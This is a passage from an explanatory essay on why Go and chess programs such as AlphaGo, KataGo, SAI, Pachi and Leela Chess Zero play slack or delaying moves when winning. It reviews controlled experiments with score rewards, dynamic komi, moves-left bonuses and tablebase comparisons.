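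He wrote that if a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional had misjudged at least one of the two moves. He compared spotting AlphaGo's errors to seeing an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye. But he did not think AlphaGo was hiding its strength on purpose, because as far as he knew, it had trained against itself and had no model of human opponents.

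DeepMind's team had information during the games that the commentators lacked, and it gives this reading some support. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, written by a reporter who was in the room, describes Hassabis passing his phone around a group of Google executives about three hours into Game 1. Their smiles suggested that they were fairly sure AlphaGo was winning, while the public commentators remained confused. In Game 2, Hassabis said, the professionals kept changing their minds about who was ahead while AlphaGo's estimate rose through the second half.

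AlphaGo's published estimates of its chance of winning Game 5 rose from 56% after move 26 to more than 70% at move 68, 76% at move 80 and 92% at move 144. *AlphaGo Edges Lee Sedol in Game 5 to Win Google DeepMind Challenge* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that Redmond, commentating live, found it "difficult to say at what point AlphaGo was ahead or behind". Yudkowsky's account predicts this steady rise, but AlphaGo's estimates could be wrong in the same way as its moves.

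One move in the same game is hard to classify. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones. Fan and colleagues call the choice foolish from a human point of view, yet the win rate barely moved. Redmond, apparently discussing the same sequence, put the loss at around five points. Saturation can't explain the steady estimate, because AlphaGo's win rate was still well below 80%. Either the move gained something in return or AlphaGo misjudged it. The commentary mostly supports the first explanation, because the dead stones soon made a large move at the bottom of the board possible. But according to the same commentary, AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game.

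Other apparent concessions were trades. In Game 2 Lee threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top, and AlphaGo took points in the centre instead. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the program SmartGo, remarked in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that points are worth the same anywhere on the board. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a stronger open-source program, would also have played move 37, AlphaGo's most famous surprise from that game, after first making one other exchange.

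People can also mistake a program's slack play when ahead for weakness. After the Go program Zen beat a professional with a two-stone handicap in 2016, one player judged its endgame so poor that it would need a very large lead to beat someone of his level. Another replied, in the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (2016), that the first player might be misled by tree search's tendency to give up points when ahead. Judges who know which program is playing are especially likely to see what they expect. A later blind assessment of Leela Zero's games reduced this problem.

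After AlphaGo lost Game 4, Yudkowsky added a note calling his post "at least partially invalidated". He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He also allowed that playing nearly even games might be a quirk of the Monte Carlo algorithm rather than a sign of very efficient play. He kept his original argument for chess, where he thought programs had long been too strong for humans to spot their errors. In Go, people could no longer dismiss a professional's complaint about a wasteful move just because AlphaGo had played it.

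### Game 4 and the mirror case

AlphaGo played Black in Game 4 and was doing well until Lee's move 78, in the middle of a large area that AlphaGo was trying to enclose. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of that move at one in ten thousand, according to a University of Toronto interview with Chris Maddison, one of its developers. It replied with a mistake at move 79. Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well and realised the error only at move 87, then clarified that he meant the output of the value network. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that this output was about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87. AlphaGo chose its moves in between while badly overestimating its position.

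AlphaGo then played a series of strange moves that lost points, although here it was behind, not ahead. The British Go Association thought the moves were meant to test Lee, who answered accurately until AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Indifference to the size of the loss is only part of the explanation. If the match version used the 10% resignation threshold from DeepMind's paper, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 10% for most of those 90 or so moves. It was therefore probably overestimating its long shots, as tree search tends to do when a threat has only one good answer. Some players objected online that certain moves were not even reasonable gambles, because they used up threats that AlphaGo might have needed later.

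Lee's move 78 probably wasn't a winning move in itself. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond reviewed the game with DeepMind's developers and became convinced that the move did not work. Another professional, Kim Myungwan, found a reply one intersection away from the one AlphaGo chose, according to a post in a 2018 forum thread about re-analysing the game.

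*Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* re-analyses the game with that program. Just before move 78, Leela Zero gave Black more than an 80% chance of winning, and it did not consider Lee's move even after about five million playouts. Leela Zero then played both sides from the position after Lee's move, with about two million playouts per move. Black's replies matched AlphaGo's until move 83, after which Black avoided AlphaGo's strange moves and won.

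This was a single game in which both sides had the same blind spots, and Leela Zero also seems to have missed Kim's reply. Because Black won, the experiment does not show how Leela Zero would have played in a lost position. But AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with KataGo, which kept a comfortable lead after Lee's move. The two results suggest that AlphaGo lost the game by misjudging how to answer Lee's move.

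DeepMind came to treat the loss as a fault it could fix. According to a second-hand account by wineandgolover in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, told an audience at Leiden University in June 2016 that AlphaGo now found the correct reply in the same position. AlphaGo still maximised its probability of winning when it played Ke Jie a year later, so DeepMind evidently fixed the mistake by improving AlphaGo's judgement of the position without changing its goal.

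### When wasted points cost the game

Giving up points is harmless only if the program can still win without them. Zen, a strong Japanese program, misjudged this in a 2017 game that it lost to the Korean professional Park Junghwan. Another professional estimated that Zen was ahead by roughly the value of komi before it let part of the lead go. It gave up more points near the end, partly because it counted some dead stones as safe and partly because of confusion over komi and the scoring rules. A player describes the game in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a forum discussion among Bill Spight, Mike Novack and others.

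In the same discussion lightvector, the programmer who later wrote KataGo, describes how earlier programs, including Zen, lost games in this way. The program overestimates its position in one part of the board, but it is so far ahead that the error doesn't matter. It then gives up points elsewhere until the error is larger than its estimated lead. For example, a program that estimates its lead at 12 points but has overvalued one group by 8 is really ahead by 4. If it then gives away 5 points, it is behind by 1, although it still estimates that it is ahead by 7.

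The participants disagreed about whether programmers should work on endgame play. Robert Jasiek argued that AlphaGo's search has holes, such as the one at move 79 of Game 4, so it should play the endgame as well as possible and keep extra points in reserve in case it makes another mistake. lightvector replied to this kind of criticism that slack moves lose a game only when combined with a misjudgement. Correcting misjudgements makes a program stronger everywhere, so lightvector thought programmers had been sensible to spend little time on the endgame.

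Spight doubted that the win rates were so reliable. In Game 5, AlphaGo's move 264 was worth 1 point when a move worth 1.25 was available. The choice may have done no harm there, but he thought the same choice could lose a different game. He suggested checking the win rates against professional game records to see whether, for example, positions rated at 80% led to wins 80% of the time. It seemed to him that programs were less accurate after 200 moves than after 100, and that late in the game they underestimated the leader's chances.

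## Controlled experiments: giving Go programs a reason to care about the margin

We cannot tell from AlphaGo's game records how it would have played with a different goal. Programmers have tested this with other Go programs by changing what each program maximises, then counting how many games it won and by how much. If a program plays slack moves because it is indifferent to the margin, a small reward for points should remove them without reducing its wins. If it plays them out of caution, the reward should still remove them, but the program should win fewer games. A program could even win more often when it also aims for points, because its estimates of its winning chances contain errors.

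### Dynamic komi

Go players had long suggested a simple fix called dynamic komi, which AlphaGo's designers left out. When a program is far ahead, it calculates as if its opponent had extra points, so that the game looks close and the moves have different win rates again. When it is far behind, it gives itself extra points instead. The real komi stays the same, and the opponent need not know about the adjustment.

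According to Baudiš, programmers were sceptical of dynamic komi because it deliberately puts false results into the search tree. Suppose Black is 20 points ahead and gives White 18 imaginary points. A playout that Black wins by 5 points then counts as a loss, so Black may reject a safe move that wins by 10 points in favour of a risky one that might win by 25. A program with exact win rates would already choose the move most likely to win, so dynamic komi could never make it win more often. If a program does win more often with dynamic komi, that is a sign that its win-rate estimates contain errors.

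Baudiš tried several versions in Pachi on the full-size board. The simplest is for handicap games, in which Black has the extra stones. The program playing Black gives White

$$7n\left(1-\frac{t}{200}\right)$$

imaginary points, where *n* is the number of handicap stones and *t* the number of moves played. With six stones this comes to 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100, and it reaches zero at move 200. A handicap stone is worth about 14 points, so this linear method hides only half of Black's advantage. The exact figure hardly mattered, as anything from 4 to 14 points per stone worked about equally well.

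The other two versions respond to the state of the game and also work in even games. A score-based method shifts the komi to bring the average score of recent playouts closer to zero. It makes large corrections early in the game and very small ones late.

The value-based method is meant to keep the program's win rate between 45% and 50%. It uses the linear method for the first 20 moves. After that, it divides the search for each move into short slices and checks the win rate after each slice. If the win rate is above 50%, the program gives its opponent one more imaginary point, and if it is below 45%, it takes one back. The same tree therefore averages playouts scored with different komi, but Baudiš found that this did little harm.

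Suppose the score is settled near the end of a game, with Black ahead by 5.5 points. Black's win rate is close to 1 with 5 imaginary points for White and close to 0 with 6, so this method would flip the komi back and forth between the two. Baudiš therefore added a ratchet, which records the lowest number of imaginary points at which the win rate fell below 45%. The program never gives that many again. He also tried letting the ratchet expire after a few moves, but Pachi played best when it never expired.

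The ratchet applies only when the program is ahead. A program that is behind can keep adjusting, because Baudiš wanted it to keep trying to even up the game. But he limited its imaginary bonus to 30 points and removed it once the board was 95% full, so that the program could detect a lost game and resign.

Baudiš then played the modified versions against the unmodified program, and against each other, in even games:

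| Version of Pachi | Opponent | Minutes per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | Unmodified | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Value-based | Unmodified | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Value-based | Unmodified | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Value-based | Unmodified | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4 |
| Score-based | Unmodified | 3.6 | 46% ± 2 |
| Score-based | Value-based | 3.6 | 43.4% ± 1.8 |

The value-based version won more games by aiming at the wrong score, so the unmodified program must have been misjudging which moves were most likely to win. If its errors had been purely random, more thinking time should have reduced them and made dynamic komi less useful. Its advantage seems to have grown instead, which points to systematic errors, although a longer search also gives the method more time to find a suitable komi. The score-based result shows that a poorly chosen komi adjustment makes the program lose more games.

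The gain was much less clear against GNU Go. The value-based version won 29% of its games and the unmodified one won 27.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Baudiš still believed there was a small real improvement, because he had seen it in many other tests.

The handicap games show whether dynamic komi helped Pachi when it was ahead or when it was behind, which games without a handicap do not. When Pachi received extra stones against GNU Go at a strong setting, it started ahead, and both the linear and the value-based methods made it win more often. When Pachi gave extra stones to a weaker GNU Go, it started behind, and only the value-based method helped.

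So Pachi turned more of its early leads into wins when it treated them as smaller than they were. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had been giving up points for safety. GNU Go's weakest setting, which uses traditional search instead of Monte Carlo tree search, made even better use of the handicap stones than Pachi did. However, Baudiš warns that its opponent was a stronger setting of GNU Go.

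Pachi was not a pure success-probability maximiser to begin with, which complicates the comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.04 of the value it gave each playout depended on the score. This small reward for margin evidently wasn't enough to solve the problem.

### A win rate for every komi

Dynamic komi is harder to use with a value network like AlphaGo's, which gives a win rate only for a komi of 7.5. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. The program played 30 million training games against itself, continuing each one until every intersection had an owner. If Black finished 3 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a win for Black at every komi up to 2.5 and as a loss from 3.5 upwards. In one position from such a game, the trained network gave Black a 68% chance of winning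 with a komi of 0.5, 51% with 3.5 and 34% with 7.5.

These extra outputs made the program stronger even without dynamic komi. In 500 even games against a version with an ordinary value network, the version with 41 outputs won 60.4%. A network that also predicted the owner of each intersection won 67.6%. Learning about the margin made the networks better at predicting the winner, probably because a final score carries more information than a win or a loss.

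Wu and colleagues then used the outputs for a new kind of dynamic komi. The program looks up the komi at which its win rate would fall between 45% and 55% and moves towards it in one jump. At the start of the game it goes 97% of the way, at about move 160 it goes half of the way, and by move 300 it goes only about 5% of the way. They tested this method and versions of Baudiš's methods against an early version of their program, with 250 games for each figure:

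| Method | Even game | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | 80.8% | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Value-based | 82.0% | 71.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 9.2% |
| Score-based, using playouts | 80.0% | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| 41 outputs | 83.2% | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |

The new method's gains with three and four handicap stones are too large to put down to chance, but its gain in even games may not be real. The tested program gave the stones, so it started every handicap game behind. The results therefore mainly concern catching up, where the danger is that the program overrates long shots. They provide little evidence about slack moves by a program that is ahead.

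The value-based method had worked best in Pachi, but here it did no better than not adjusting the komi. Wu and colleagues explain that a network's win rate changes more with each point of komi than an average of playouts does, so a method that moves one point at a time is too slow. When they replaced the 41-output network with an ordinary one and could adjust the komi only in the playouts, their own method also lost nearly all of its advantage, winning 10.4% of its games with four stones.

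### How SAI shifts its attention to closer scores

SAI calculates a win rate for every komi from only two outputs, the expected margin and the steepness of the S-shaped curve from the theory of saturation. To learn these numbers from wins and losses alone, it sometimes restarts a training game from the middle, with the komi changed so that the position looks even. In earlier work on a 7 by 7 board, Morandin and colleagues could not estimate the two numbers accurately without these restarts.

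They then changed how SAI values a position, using two settings, λ and μ, each between 0 and 1, with λ at least as large as μ. At the start of each search, SAI takes its current win rate *p* and calculates two target win rates between *p* and 0.5:

$$0.5\lambda+(1-\lambda)p \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\mu+(1-\mu)p$$

Next, it works out how many points it would have to give away to bring its win rate down to each target. This gives a range of handicaps. SAI then values every position in the search by its average win rate over that range:

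$$\frac{1}{x_\lambda-x_\mu}\int_{x_\mu}^{x_\lambda}p(x)\,dx$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the win rate in the position with *x* bonus points, and a negative *x* is a handicap. If λ and μ are equal, SAI uses the win rate at that single handicap.

For example, suppose SAI is 10 points ahead and the steepness of the curve is 1. The table shows how much a position's value falls if the lead drops to 9 points.

| λ | μ | Handicaps considered, in points | Fall in value |
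|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00008 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 8.9 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.23 |

The first row is ordinary win-rate maximisation. Setting λ to 0.5 makes the lost point count about 500 times as much, easily enough to stand out from small errors in the win rates. It still gives some weight to the real score, because the range starts at a handicap of 0. With both settings at 1, SAI starts each search as if the game were even and plays for every point. This is close to Baudiš's value-based method, which also judges moves at a single shifted komi.

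### What the extra points cost

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings with three strong networks on a 9 by 9 board. Each network played against itself and three weaker ones, with the opponent on the ordinary setting. The weakest opponent was still better than a strong amateur. In a later version of the work, they also tested whether the changes were statistically significant when SAI switched to the new settings only while its win rate was above 50% or 70%.

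The table gives results for White, with 600 games behind each percentage. Margins are averages over the games White won.

| White's setting | Wins against itself | Margin | Wins against weakest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0, above 70% | 66.2% | 16.5 | 96.8% | 16.7 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0, above 50% | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5, above 50% | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |
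| λ = 1, μ = 1, always | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Against the weakest opponent, the mild setting added about 10 points to White's margin without visibly lowering its win rate. A drop of less than about two percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed in 600 games. But if White had been giving up those 10 points for safety, it should have lost noticeably more often once it stopped.

Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered White's win rate by 5 percentage points when SAI used it above an estimated win rate of 50%, a statistically significant drop. With the 70% threshold, the drop was 3 percentage points and could be due to chance. Some of the extra margin therefore came at the expense of wins. An equal opponent can exploit a risk that a weak one misses, and a 9 by 9 game is rarely safe at a win rate just above 50%.

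Stronger settings added less margin for each win lost. Moving from the mild setting to λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, with both settings used only above 50%, added another 4.9 points to White's margin in self-play but lowered its win rate by another 11.7 percentage points. With the greediest setting, used all the time, White won by less than with the mild one and lost far more often. The greediest setting hurt Black even more, reducing its self-play win rate from 30% to 0.5%.

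Part of the damage came from positions where SAI was behind. In those positions, the formula raises the win rate instead of lowering it, so a losing position looks even and SAI has less reason to search for a way to win. Switching the setting on only when SAI was ahead avoided this.

Overrating a bad position sometimes helped against a much weaker opponent, which was likely to make mistakes later. In games where Black started with two stones, setting λ to 0.5 raised the win rates of two of the three networks from under 5% to 12% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference to the third.

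The average margins slightly overstate the benefit of the greedy settings because they leave out lost games. If riskier play turns some narrow wins into losses, the average margin of the remaining wins goes up even if no individual margin does. This can't explain the 10 extra points against the weakest opponent, where the number of wins hardly changed.

### A blind comparison with Leela Zero

A larger margin does not by itself prove that a program played fewer slack moves, so Morandin and colleagues asked two strong amateurs to look for slack moves without knowing which program had played them.

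Morandin and colleagues first had a very strong 9 by 9 version of Leela Zero play 200 games as White against SAI's weakest test network, and it won them all. One of the strong SAI networks, with λ = 1 and μ = 0, won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent. They drew 20 wins at random from each set, shuffled them and removed the names. The two amateurs, ranked 3 dan and 4 dan, independently estimated the final score of each game and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

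They found no such moves in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 wins (55%) and in 18 of SAI's (90%). The average winning margin was 6.3 points for Leela Zero and 16.0 for SAI. In the 32 of 40 games where both amateurs considered their score reliable, the averages were 6.0 and 15.0.

With only 20 games each, the difference in suboptimal moves is fairly uncertain. Morandin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.013 from a chi-squared test, but an exact test, which is safer for such small numbers, gives about 0.03. Both programs also play better than amateurs, who may therefore miss slack moves or mistake strong moves for slack ones.

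A bigger problem is that the two programs used different networks as well as different goals. Leela Zero was much stronger, winning 359 of 400 games against this version of SAI. A stronger program may get far ahead sooner and then have more moves left on which to waste points. Leela Zero's network may also have learned to choose differently between equally good moves.

The larger experiment avoids this problem for the margin, though not for the count of slack moves. With the same SAI networks playing White against the same opponent, changing from the ordinary setting to λ = 1 and μ = 0 raised the average margin from 7.5 to 16.6 points. This increase is very close to the gap between Leela Zero and SAI in the blind comparison, so the difference in goal could account for most of that gap.

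A match against a person hinted at the same thing. SAI used its ordinary setting against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength, and gave up two points of komi after each win. Playing White with a komi of 7.5, it won the first game by 2.5 points, so Oh was 5 points ahead on the board. SAI won the next two games with komi of 5.5 and 3.5. When Oh resigned the third game, he thought two more points would have won it for him, which would put him only 2 or 3 points ahead on the board.

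So SAI held Oh to a smaller lead when it needed to. Its own analysis also suggested that its play was suboptimal from move 20 of the first game onward. But Oh missed a winning sequence in the third game, and two games are too few to distinguish slack play from ordinary variation.

### KataGo's reward for points

The programmer lightvector, whose real name is David Wu, made the margin part of KataGo's goal. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives two reasons: to make the program more useful for analysing human games and to improve its play in handicap games. KataGo receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a score utility:

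$$c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{w}\right)$$

Here *x* is the final margin, *x*₀ is KataGo's estimate of *x* at the start of the search, *w* is the width of the board and *c* is the weight given to the score. In KataGo's original training run, *c* was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that. The arctangent term, including the factor 2/π, stays between −1 and 1, so the score utility stays between −*c* and *c*, while a win is worth 2 more than a loss.

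The arctangent curve is steep in the middle and flattens out on both sides. With *c* = 0.4 on a full-size board, one point more than expected is worth about 0.013, and 20 points more are worth about 0.21. A 1% chance of gaining 100 points is worth about a quarter as much as one certain point, whereas with a straight line the two would be worth the same. Wu chose this shape so that KataGo would pick up points in simple and likely ways without pursuing improbable large gains. It also keeps KataGo from giving too much weight to improbable large losses.

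A curve that flattens out can saturate, just as a win rate can. If KataGo always centred the curve on a tied game, an extra point at a lead of 40 would be worth less than a fifth of its value in a close game. KataGo therefore moves the centre to its expected margin before every search, so the next point falls on the steep part of the curve however far ahead it is.

KataGo's network predicts both the final margin and its uncertainty. To calculate the score utility, the program averages the utility curve over a bell-shaped distribution of possible scores. Using only the expected margin would give the wrong utility for a position that might end in either a small or a huge win.

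In a close game, winning matters much more than points. If the steepness of the win-rate curve is 1 and KataGo is 2 points ahead, one more point adds about 16 times as much through its effect on the chance of winning as through the score utility. Beyond a lead of about 5 points, or a win rate of 99.3%, win rates are no longer informative, and the score utility counts for more and begins to decide between moves.

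But this is not a strict tie-break, because with the weight from the original run, KataGo would choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by up to two thirds of a percentage point if the move gained one extra expected point.

When KataGo is behind, it can still give up points for a chance to win. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector describes a position where one move almost certainly loses by about 4 points. KataGo instead chooses a move that leads to a complicated game, which it loses by 20 points on average but occasionally wins. He says its goal "blends winning and score".

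Wu's experiments do not show how much the blend reduces KataGo's chance of winning, because none of the shorter training runs that each leave out one technique leaves out the score utility. The blend can't be very harmful, because KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, with the same number of playouts per move. One of the shorter runs left out the network's predictions of the score and of who would own each intersection, and it took about two days to reach a strength that the full version reached in about 1.2. KataGo therefore improved faster by also learning about the margin, as the 41-output network did.

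As of May 2024, KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, contained two further adjustments for lopsided games. One of them applies to handicap games and, unlike dynamic komi, does not alter the score. Instead, KataGo calculates as if it were stronger or weaker than its opponent, depending on the handicap. This makes it play more safely or more aggressively and, according to a comment in the file, greatly improves its play in such games.

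The other adjustment cuts KataGo's search to 40% of its usual length when its evaluation of the game rises above 0.95, so that people don't have to wait for a program that is clearly winning. A shorter search makes random errors larger when the differences between moves are smallest. According to the file, this adjustment should be switched off for controlled matches, and anyone studying how KataGo plays when ahead would also need to switch it off.

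### What a weak secondary objective can and cannot fix

All of these programs blend the two goals, so somebody has to decide how much winning probability a point is worth. Using points only to break ties in win rate would rarely affect the choice of move, because noisy win rates are rarely exactly equal. A program would still choose a move rated 0.9999 over one rated 0.9998, even if doing so lost 10 points. To make the tie-break useful, the programmer must decide how close two win rates have to be to count as equal, and this threshold limits how much winning probability the program may give up for points.

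SAI's results suggest that a program far ahead of a weaker opponent can play for a larger margin with very little loss in its chance of winning. Most of the points it had been giving away did not make the win safer. Against an equal opponent, playing for points reduces the chance of winning more, and a program should wait until its win rate is well above 50% before it starts to collect them.

Dynamic komi shows that rewarding points can increase wins, but only by compensating for poor estimates. Its value-based form helped Pachi but not the program with 41 outputs, so a remedy tuned to one program's errors may not work for another's.

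Points kept in reserve also protect a program that has slightly overvalued a group, but not one that is about to lose a group worth 50 points. A network that misjudges such a group will usually get both the win rate and the expected margin wrong, so adding the margin to the goal does not expose the error. KataGo already had its score utility when attackers learned to beat it by making it misjudge large groups.

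A reward for points also gives a program no reason to finish sooner, because it could collect every available point and still take as long as the rules allow. To favour faster wins, a program needs speed as its secondary objective, and some chess programs estimate the number of moves left for this purpose.

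## Comparison with perfect play: won chess endgames and solved Go endgames

Chess has no margin of victory, since checkmate with a single rook counts the same as checkmate with two queens, so a chess program that plays slackly in a won game wastes time instead of points. Programmers have calculated the correct result of every chess position with only a few pieces left. In these positions, unlike in the Go games discussed so far, we can tell a wasteful move from one that throws away the win. Some Go endgames also have exact solutions.

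### Tablebases and the fifty-move rule

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result of every position with a particular set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. To build one, a computer starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards one move at a time. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

The fifty-move rule prevents a winning player from delaying forever. If each side makes fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw. Any capture or pawn move resets the count to zero.

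Tablebases can measure progress in two ways. One is distance to mate, the number of moves until checkmate if the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. This measure ignores the fifty-move rule, so in a few positions the fastest mate comes too late and the game is a draw. The other is the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move. A program that always reduces this number while keeping the win will never run into the fifty-move rule.

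A program that minimises the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move can still play very oddly. Suppose White can force mate in three moves but can also push a pawn without spoiling the win. The program pushes the pawn, because that takes only one move. It may even capture a protected pawn with its queen, and lose the queen at once, if its remaining rook is enough to win. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, a list of settings for an open-source chess program, includes an option to use this measure to play faster "but not necessarily optimally".

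### Leela Chess Zero's delayed wins

Leela Chess Zero, which copies AlphaZero's design, counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and looks for the move with the highest expected value. In a position it cannot lose, this is the same as maximising the probability of winning.

Users of the chess program Leela call the way it plays when it is winning easily "trolling". Oliver Brausch, who wrote a chess program of his own, reports in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020) that Leela "sacrifices pieces for nothing" in won endgames and plays properly only when the fifty-move limit is close. He posted the full record of a fast game between Leela and Stockfish, a leading program of a more traditional kind.

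Brausch considered the game won for Leela from move 40. By move 55 Leela had a knight and three pawns against a lone bishop, but it didn't move a pawn until move 73. At move 93 Stockfish calculated that Leela could force mate in 26. Leela gave away a pawn at move 107. From move 129 it could have promoted its last pawn to a queen, but it waited until move 135 and then chose a rook. At move 143 it moved that rook away from the knight it was protecting, and Stockfish's king took the knight.

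That left a king and rook against a bare king, which never takes more than 16 moves to win with perfect play. Leela took 49, one short of the 50-move limit.

Leela's evaluations suggest why it finally moved to finish the game. Just after losing the knight, it rated its position at +70 pawns. The rating then sank gradually to +7 at move 183, forty moves into the fifty-move rule's count, although Leela had lost no more material. By the conversion formula from Leela's next release, its expected value fell from more than 0.99 to about 0.9. Three moves later the rating jumped to its maximum, and Leela mated without further delay.

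Leela probably played aimlessly early in the count because nearly every move led to a position it rated as won. Later, its search probably began to reach draws under the fifty-move rule, so aimless moves received lower values than useful ones. A deadline should have this effect if the cause was a lack of urgency. Avoiding risk is a poor explanation, because giving away the knight removed no danger. But this was one game, and Leela spent only a few seconds on most of its late moves, so a longer search might have found the mate sooner.

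Stockfish's scoring favours faster mates. It uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that the opponent will make the best reply instead of averaging over many replies. When it finds a forced mate, it scores the position far above any ordinary one, minus a small amount for each move the mate will take, so mate in three scores higher than mate in seven.

Some of Leela's disappointing results were not cases of delay. An early version played eight games against the grandmaster Andrew Tang, with one minute per player, and Tang drew three. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that all three draws involved the fifty-move rule and a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. If the fortresses really were unbreakable, Leela had no win left to delay. A September 2018 post in the thread where Brausch later described his game also mentions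 a bug in how Leela's training had handled the fifty-move rule.

The same thread contains a possible example of a wasted win. Leela had a rook and a minor piece (a bishop or knight) against two minor pieces, and it exchanged down to a rook and pawn against a bishop. One user looked up the new position in a tablebase and found that it was a draw. Another thought Leela could have won by delaying the exchange.

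### Predicting how many moves are left

In May 2020 Leela's programmers announced a new network output, called moves-left, that predicts how much longer the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists several potential uses for it. The first is to make the search take a shorter route to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'". Another is to choose moves the same way in training games, so that the network itself learns not to shuffle.

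The search uses the prediction to add a bonus to the value of positions that shorten a won game. With the default settings in Leela Chess Zero's list, the bonus is

$$\min(sd,\ 0.03)\times(1.65\,Q-0.65\,Q^2)$$

Here *d* is the number of moves by which a position is expected to shorten the game, *s* is a small constant, and *Q* is the value of the position before the move. The second factor rises from 0.90 at *Q* = 0.8 to 1 at *Q* = 1. The bonus applies only when a position's value is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Below −0.80, Leela favours moves that lead to longer losses.

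Like KataGo's reward for points, this blends two goals instead of only breaking ties. A bonus of 0.03 counts as much as lowering the chance of a draw by three percentage points. That is small in an undecided game, but far more than the usual difference between two moves that both win easily.

The programmers introduced the bonus cautiously. *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, the notes for a later test release, gives the default threshold as 1.0, which kept the bonus off unless users changed it. Some users tried much stronger settings. Pfannschmidt (2020), in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, recommended a maximum bonus of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 for an early network he had helped train. He said that with these settings the network would choose the quickest win whenever possible, and that users would most likely see much less shuffling.

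The bonus does not seem to have changed Leela's strength. In *Lc0 26.2 10x128 nets vs Stockfish 12*, Moisan-Plante played the same network against Stockfish for 1,000 games with the bonus and 1,000 without it. Leela scored 44.7% of the points with the bonus and 44.5% without, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the test software ended a game once the programs' evaluations had stayed extremely one-sided for five moves, which cut out most of the stage in which the bonus would have mattered.

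A user in *Why do the latest Sergio Vieri 384x30b networks scale so badly?* (2020) reasoned that if Leela had been delaying wins without ever missing one, finishing sooner should not affect its strength. But the user also noted that the bonus changes Leela's objective, which could affect its strength. Moisan-Plante's result suggests that any loss of strength was small in games that were still undecided.

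The evidence on game length is weaker. In *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson, who also trained networks for Leela, replied to Hamster that the moves-left output did not appear to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce trolling, though he gave no figures. In *KataGo*, a discussion on Leela's mailing list, Smith (2021) described trolling as the chess equivalent of slack play in Go and suggested that training should reward a mate on move 20 more than a mate on move 197. Another member replied that the moves-left output was already a trick of this kind, but that the project lacked the experiments to tell whether it had helped.

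### How often Leela spoils the result

Leela wasted time in Brausch's game without losing the win, but one game is not enough to estimate how often it spoils a win. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured this by having Leela choose a move in about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They covered nine kinds of endgame and left out positions where every move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

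They tested a strong network and a weak one that had received only 60 updates after starting from random play. Each network played with no search and then with a search of 400 simulations, a small number for a program like Leela. Adding up their figures for the nine endgames gives these totals:

| Network | Search | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 2,062,448 | 10% |
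| Weak | 400 simulations | 171,949 | 0.8% |
| Strong | None | 47,586 | 0.2% |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

With its strong network and a small search, Leela spoiled the result about once in 29,000 positions. More than half of the 714 mistakes came in endgames with one pawn on each side, where a single king move can decide the game.

The strong network made no mistakes with a king and rook against a king, even without searching. Yet a different version of Leela shuffled for 49 moves against Stockfish in the same ending. Both results can be true because a move counts as correct if it keeps the win, even if it brings mate no closer. Haque and colleagues did not measure how much time the correct moves wasted. They left for later work how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from mate, and how often it would then run into the fifty-move rule.

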